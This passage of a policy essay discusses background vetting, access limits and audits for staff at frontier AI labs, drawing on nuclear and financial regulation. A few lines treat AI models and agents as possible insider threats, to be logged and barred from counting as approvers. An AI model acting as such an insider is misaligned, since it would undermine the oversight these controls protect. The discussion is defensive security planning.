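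If the government confused an engineer with someone else, the engineer would lose a job without learning why, and the lab could not explain because it would not know the reason either. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). It ruled for an engineer who lost his job at a defense contractor after the government revoked his clearance, relying on informants whom he could not question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized the government to take away someone's livelihood in this way. Labs and agencies could reduce the risk by letting the person respond to a summary of the concern in front of a second official, and by finding them other work in the meantime.

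### A law that requires vetting

A federal statute could give labs the access to FBI records that section 149 gives nuclear operators, probably for about $13 a person, or $65,000 for a lab with 5,000 staff. If the statute required the checks rather than just allowing them, it would also trigger existing exemptions in laws that would otherwise still bind the lab, including the Fair Chance Act and California's seven-year limit on reporting convictions.

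Congress could require vetting at AI labs without licensing the labs first. The nuclear fingerprint rule already applies to companies that have only told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they intend to apply for a license, if their staff will see protected security information. An AI law could likewise apply to anyone with access to the weights of models above a certain capability, wherever they worked.

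The main objection is that a criminal record check catches few insiders, so the law might burden thousands of people for a modest gain. Officials could also add conditions later, and some advocates already want more scrutiny of foreign staff. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, the group Humans First warns that foreign nationals working at AI companies could expose sensitive information. A statute should therefore bar companies from using the records to discriminate by national origin, as the nuclear fingerprint rule does.

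Lyons (2026) says in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee is also paid by a program tied to the Chinese military, because no law requires foreign entities to disclose such programs. This is the gap that most concerns him, and a criminal record check would not fill it. He also proposed rewards or immigration benefits for people in those programs who come forward, which could help an engineer under pressure from abroad who may fear losing his visa as much as his job.

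### Licenses and contracts

Under a licensing system, a regulator could set a standard for vetting, inspect labs for compliance and punish those that ignored it. But no federal agency licenses AI development, and the president's executive order of June 2, 2026, offers labs a voluntary review of new models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

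Several bills would go further. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would examine what the models can do, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to release them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar under which a federal department would authorize the development of advanced models. Either bill would give the government a chance to ask how a lab vets its staff, but the summaries of both focus on models.

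The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would have an official in the Commerce Department license independent organizations to assess AI companies' practices, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Those assessors could review staff vetting as FINRA reviews fingerprint files, if the standards required it.

Licensing would take years to set up, and a government that can withhold a license over staffing could use that power for other ends. Licensing makes more sense if Congress wants to regulate AI development for broader safety reasons than if the only goal is background checks.

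Contracts are faster because the government already buys from most of the leading labs. Companies that hold classified contracts must run a program to detect insider threats, and the government clears the staff who need classified information for the work. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would extend this approach. The bill would cover any company that has or seeks at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if the company or the developer of the model it uses spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years.

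Those companies would report their policies on vetting, insider threats and the protection of model weights when they bid, and recertify them every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk. The bill would require labs to describe their vetting but would set no minimum standard, so a lab with a weak program could comply by describing it accurately. The reports would still be useful, because the Pentagon could compare labs and prefer the careful ones.

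Contract terms don't bind a lab that declines government business or that the government won't buy from. The Vanguard USA notes that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced in May, amid a dispute over military use of the company's models. A security rule that depends on procurement could therefore stop applying to a lab because of an unrelated dispute. Access to FBI records also requires a law, not just a contract term.

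### Narrow preemption, and the broad kind

Congress could leave vetting voluntary and override only the state rules that hinder it. Just Security proposes overriding the procedural requirements of California's investigative reporting law for defined sensitive roles, while leaving the law's other protections intact.

Abolishing the right to see a report would remove a protection against other people's mistakes. Congress could keep most of that protection by delaying the copy or by letting the lab provide a summary that leaves out sources and methods. Federal law already allows something similar after investigations of workplace misconduct. An employer that punishes someone after such an investigation must give them a summary but need not identify its sources.

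A much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a legal newsletter. The bipartisan House draft might not help with vetting, because California's rules on background reports and convictions apply to every employer and are hardly laws on AI development. SB 53 is a law on AI development, so unless the final text made an exception, the act could end labs' duty to protect safety staff without removing the obstacles to screening them. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

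The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may act faster than Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. A state could add requirements for labs or relax its own employment rules for sensitive jobs. Only Congress could let labs receive FBI records directly or give them immunity from federal antitrust claims for sharing what they know.

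## Designing a vetting program for an AI lab

A lab does not need a new law to decide who can access its model weights, what to ask those people before granting access, or what to record afterwards. Labs have published much more about protecting the weights than about choosing the people who handle them.

### What labs do now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists weight security as a shared element and defines it as measures that keep unauthorized actors from getting the model weights. An insider already has authorization, so a company could take such measures without vetting anyone.

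In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals and deadlines, Anthropic suggested that the most advanced models may need governance "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation than to today's approach to software". Its goals for its own staff are about monitoring. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, whether people or AI models. The public version does not mention background checks, though the redacted parts might.

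Anthropic makes those redactions partly to keep attackers from learning about its defenses, but it gives the full text to every full-time employee. An engineer recruited by an intelligence service could therefore read the redacted details.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, covered basic insider risk but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. Its main published controls on insiders date from 2025, when it reported limiting outbound data, controlling the software on staff computers, and requiring two people to authorize certain actions.

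OpenAI has a dedicated insider-risk program, according to a company statement in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. It also tightened access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the changes. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI accepts that such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Insiders matter most during development because staff can use a model long before the public can.

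The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates leading labs at about level 3 on a five-level security scale that the research organization RAND published in 2024. A level 3 system can probably stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, while a level 5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The RAND report advised labs to cut the number of people with access to model weights and to set up insider threat programs. Nevo, who worked on that report, has since proposed a national program to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

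The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to make security level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, has written the most detailed personnel rules for AI labs. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every position one of five sensitivity levels.

| Level | Background check | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form modeled on the one for security clearances | Confidentiality and monitoring |
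| 3 | Same form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and references | Also notice of travel, and two-person approval of critical operations |
| 5, for people with custody of weights | Same as level 4 | Also special custody rules, and restrictions after leaving |

Everyone would repeat the screening, every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though the task force notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited and doubt that it can stop a determined state without government help.

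### What access limits take off vetting

A lab can reduce the problem before it investigates anyone's past. Suppose 1 in 1,000 employees is a recruited insider, as in the earlier example of five among 5,000, and a state recruits each one separately. The table gives the chance that the people with access include enough insiders to take the weights.

| Who can move the weights | No vetting | Vetting that removes half the insiders |
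|---|---|---|
| Any one of 100 people | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Any one of 20 people | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Any two of 100 people, acting together | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Any two of 20 people, acting together | 0.02% | 0.005% |

A two-person rule with no vetting would help more than vetting that removes half the insider threats, a far better result than any in the evidence on background checks. Cutting the group from 100 people to 20 would also help more than such vetting.

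The two-person figures are optimistic because they treat each recruitment as independent. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one engineer can use him to find the next, as Cuba used Marta Rita Velazquez to find Ana Belen Montes. An insider could also borrow a colleague's credentials, or ask for approval from someone who never reads the requests. A lab should therefore occasionally send its approvers a request they ought to refuse and count how many approve it.

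Organizations that depend on two-person control still vet their staff. Public Technical Identifiers manages the master key that lets computers check that internet addresses are genuine. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that neglecting personnel security would jeopardize multi-person control. The two measures support each other because, with two-person control, vetting only has to reduce the chance that a small group includes two dishonest people, which is much easier than guaranteeing that a large group includes none.

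Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* goes further and recommends that nobody have standing access to the most critical systems. Thiergart and colleagues would also ban live coding on the machines that hold the weights and let those machines run only code that others have tested and signed. An engineer could then submit a training job without being able to open the weights file. If a lab did all of this, far fewer than 100 people might have real power over the weights.

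The same rules apply to AI agents, which labs now treat as possible insiders. An agent has no past to investigate, but a lab can log what it does. When a request needs a second person's approval, the lab can also refuse to count an agent's approval, because an engineer who controls the agent could otherwise approve his own request.

### What to copy, adapt and leave out

| Element | Decision | Main reason |
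|---|---|---|
| Scope by access | Copy from nuclear | Job titles miss contractors and badly configured accounts |
| Named decision-maker | Copy from nuclear | Someone outside the hiring team has to answer for each decision |
| Identity check in person | Copy from nuclear | It is the best defense against borrowed identities |
| Credit check | Adapt | Useful where bribery is a risk, so limit it to people with sensitive access |
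| Psychological test | Leave out | It looks for disturbance, and the law makes it risky |
| Random drug tests | Leave out | They have little to do with theft of weights |
| Colleague reporting | Adapt | Engineers leave more evidence in logs than in their manner |
| Rechecks | Adapt | Yearly for a few people, rarely for most |
| Termination records | Adapt from finance | Write them at once, but share them only on request |
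| Outside audit | Copy from nuclear, and add tests | Paperwork alone will not expose an invented interview |

A vetting program must cover vendors' staff as well as the lab's own employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They had this access for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. Nobody took model weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, but a program limited to employees would not have vetted these contractors.

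A lab also has to know which models it has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends an inventory that covers models without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone with access to one of these could do more harm than someone with access to the public version.

Outside evaluators are a harder case. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators who will see more of its models and internal information than outsiders usually do. That access calls for vetting, but a lab that could refuse evaluators on vague grounds could exclude a critic. Nuclear operators must admit staff whom the regulator has certified, and a similar rule could prevent this. The evaluators' own organization, or an agency, could vet them to the lab's standard and certify the result.

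A lab can take most of its rules for the officials who decide on access from the newer vetting rule for some reactors, as published in the eCFR. Under that rule, the operator must name its reviewing officials and have them review every grant of access once a year, and applicants may correct the file before a final refusal. A lab should add that the official may not report to the head of research, who wants the hire to go through, and that a second official must agree before anyone gets custody of model weights.

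Every applicant should show photo ID in person. A credit report is worth getting for people who handle model weights, mainly as a reason to talk with them about what it shows.

A lab that leaves out psychological tests can still support staff under strain. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests counseling and ethics advisers for safety and security teams. Random drug tests might make sense for armed guards or for electricians at a data center, but not for programmers.

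**Colleague reporting.** Nuclear staff take a course in spotting strange behavior, but in an AI lab it would flag many researchers who are anxious about a deadline. A lab should instead ask staff to report approaches from outsiders and specific conduct, such as unexplained copying, hidden outside jobs or the use of someone else's badge. Logs should cover internal models as well as files. Just Security recommends recording what people ask an internal model and what it answers, because the model can produce sensitive information on request.

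**Rechecks.** The federal government is replacing reinvestigations, done every five to ten years, with automated checks. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), these checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to each agency. A private lab can cover only part of that list because it cannot search the government's terrorism or financial crime files.

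The lab should record why each person leaves, as a broker-dealer must on Form U5. It should do this within days and send the person a copy. It should also review which files the person accessed in their last 90 days. If another employer asks about them and has their signed release, the lab can answer from a record made at the time.

### A lab of 5,000 people

Suppose 100 of a lab's 5,000 people can move model weights, 600 work closely with unreleased models, and 4,300 do neither. Just Security proposes three similar groups. The checks below are one possible design. All the times and costs are assumptions, including $100 an hour for an investigator's time and outside screening fees of $2,500, $500 and $150 a person for the three groups, respectively.

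| | Can move weights | Near unreleased models | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 600 | 4,300 |
| Checks before access | All those to the right, plus 10 years of history, a long interview, 4 references and a second official's approval | All those to the right, plus 7 years of employment, 2 references the person did not list, a credit report, and questions on outside work and foreign ties | Identity in person, right to work, sanctions lists, 3 years of employment, court records |
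| Rechecks | Interview, records and credit every year | Updated answers and records every year | Court records every 3 years |
| Time to complete | 6 to 8 weeks | 3 to 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Investigator's hours per person | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| First check, per person | $6,500 | $1,700 | $350 |
| First check, whole group | $650,000 | $1,020,000 | $1,505,000 |
| Rechecks, whole group, per year | $200,000 | $300,000 | $215,000 |

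The first round costs about $3.2 million and takes 19,800 hours, or ten investigators working for a year. After that, rechecks cost $715,000 a year. If the lab hires 1,000 people a year in the same proportions, their first checks add $635,000. Five people to read logs and look into reports would cost another $1 million a year. These yearly costs total about $2.35 million, or $470 per employee, excluding the time staff spend on forms and interviews.

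Vetting the 100 people with custody of model weights takes a fifth of the first round's hours and costs less than half as much as vetting the ordinary staff. A lab with little money should start with them.

New staff could start work before their deeper checks finish. A training engineer who joins in March would pass the ordinary checks before her first day, then use released models while investigators contacted her references. Once those checks finished in April, she could begin working with an unreleased model. If her job later required custody of model weights, she would have the longer interview then. A nuclear plant cannot do this as easily because its workers usually need access to the site.

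The weakest assumption is that the middle group has 600 people. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic staff "heavily" use an unreleased successor to Mythos 5. If 3,000 of the 5,000 people belonged in the middle group, the first round would cost $6.4 million and take 43,800 hours, a year's work for 22 investigators. The lab could avoid this by grouping people by what their access lets them do. Someone who uses an unreleased model through a logged tool, with the model's safeguards on, could stay in the ordinary group. Anyone who can switch the safeguards off, or who tests the model for weapons knowledge, belongs in the middle group.

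Thiergart and colleagues would ask everyone, even at the lowest level, to fill in the long disclosure form. That seems a mistake for the 4,300. The form would record debts, relatives abroad and past troubles in one place, and a foreign intelligence service could use the file to choose whom to approach. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. A lab should collect these details only from people whose access justifies the risk of holding them, and keep the answers on a separate system.

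### What to start first

The longest steps have to start early, even though they will finish last. The durations here are rough guesses for a lab that already has a security team.

| Step | Time to complete | Waits on new law? |
|---|---|---|
| List every account that can read weights, and close those nobody needs | 2 to 4 weeks | No |
| Name the reviewing officials and someone to hear appeals | 1 month | No |
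| Require two people to approve any movement of weights | 1 to 3 months | No |
| Vet the 100 people who can move weights | 3 to 6 months | No |
| Train all staff, and vet the 600 | 6 to 9 months | No |
| Vet everyone else, and commission the first outside audit | 12 months | No |
| Build isolated networks and secure rooms | 1 to 3 years | No |
| Get chips with stronger built-in protection for weights | Several years | No |
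| Check names against government intelligence | Unknown | Possibly |
| Get FBI records and notices of new arrests | Unknown | Yes |
| Share dismissal records with legal protection | Unknown | Yes |

The first two steps cost almost nothing, and the list of accounts will probably change the plan. A lab that thought 100 people could read its weights might find that 300 can, and closing the extra 200 accounts is cheaper than vetting their owners.

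Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to measures that need years of notice, because chip makers have to design protections into a chip before they finalize it. Isolating systems can take less time than a lab expects. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of isolated research environments and planned to run models in isolated systems "in the near future".

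*Personnel Screening*, a later draft from the SL5 Task Force, offers two routes for the people at the top. A lab can use the sensitivity levels on its own or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides. The task force considers the partnership stronger but notes that it may depend on new legal authority.

The government already has a category that would suit weight custodians, which Walsh and colleagues describe: "public trust" positions, whose holders go through federal vetting without needing classified information. But only people who work for the government or on its behalf can get this vetting, and an agency has to start the process. A lab with a government contract might be able to arrange it for the staff working on that contract. Congress would probably have to extend eligibility to cover anyone else.

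### Where the fit is poor

Vetting might drive researchers away. Every nuclear plant requires background checks, so a welder who dislikes them has to leave the industry, but an AI researcher can move to a lab with lighter vetting or go abroad, and will still know the methods that the vetting was meant to protect. Chinese researchers would have the most reason to go, since questions about foreign ties would affect them most. Just Security cites figures showing that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. If vetting drove away ten of a lab's best researchers, the lab could lose more secrets than the vetting protected.

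A lab can reduce this risk by vetting most staff lightly. In the example, 86 percent would face checks much like those at many large employers. Researchers who objected to the interviews could decline custody of weights and submit their jobs to people who have it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* advises labs to survey staff before tightening security, and a lab should also record how many people turn down access or mention vetting when they resign. No lab seems to have published such numbers, so the fear of losing researchers is reasonable but untested. The first lab to try vetting will take the risk, and other labs can learn from the result.

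Vetting and access limits could also harm research. Dividing a lab into compartments makes it harder for researchers to see one another's work and catch mistakes, and can hide a dangerous project from colleagues who would have objected. Nuclear plants are a poor guide here because they run a known process and depend much less on staff having new ideas.

Most of the measures above restrict copying but not conversation. A researcher can read a colleague's results and query a model without being able to export the model. These measures do not protect algorithmic secrets, which people can pass on by talking. A lab could confine its most valuable methods to a few dozen people, but that would slow down everyone else who could have used them. For most methods, accepting some leakage is probably the better choice. Where a lab does create a compartment, someone outside it with no stake in the project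 should be able to see the work inside.

The hardest problem is how fast an insider can steal a model. Someone who wants to damage a reactor usually has to get past guards and searches, and each obstacle gives the operator time to respond. If a model takes up two terabytes and an insider has a ten-gigabit connection, copying it takes about 27 minutes, which is too fast for a yearly interview or a colleague's report to stop it. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* cites a 2026 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

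A lab can build something like a fence by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At ten megabits a second, the same copy would take about 18 days. The limit would have to be below 2.8 megabits a second for it to take more than 67 days. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to be physical, so that it holds even when other defenses fail. A low limit is easier to apply to unreleased models, because servers that answer millions of customers send out far more data than that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also recommends protecting unreleased models first. An insider could still carry out a drive, so the task force wants two people present at all times in the rooms where staff can reach the weights.

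Sharing records makes less sense for labs than for power plants. The nuclear database is useful because hundreds of contract workers move from plant to plant. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a bad entry from one of them could end a career, and the database would be so small that people could guess whom each entry described.

This objection is largely right, and labs should not build a database. They can get much of the benefit by checking one candidate at a time. The new employer would ask the candidate to sign a release, then ask the candidate's previous lab a few fixed questions, such as whether the person took files, hid outside work, or left during an unfinished inquiry. Each lab would decide for itself what to do with the answers.

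Finally, no regulator inspects an AI lab's vetting program. A lab could announce a careful program, drop the interviews when hiring picked up, and face no fine. The government is focused on models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the federal framework for examining new models before release has no published criteria, and the White House intends to keep the framework secret. Outsiders would not learn from it whether a lab vets its staff.

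Regulators also miss things, as FINRA did for years at Barclays, and private reviewers can be blunt. METR was given non-public material to review Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research dangerously. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of such reports and approve the reviewers.

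No AI lab seems to have commissioned outside audits of its staff vetting. A lab could ask an auditor to choose files at random, call the references, submit an invented applicant to see whether the vetting catches the fake, and check that everyone with an account has been vetted. The contract should let the auditor publish the number of failures, without names, and require the lab to announce publicly if it ends the audits. The lab could still cancel the whole program, which a nuclear operator cannot do, but customers and staff would find out. Three years of audits without a failure would be a reason to ask how the auditor chose the files.
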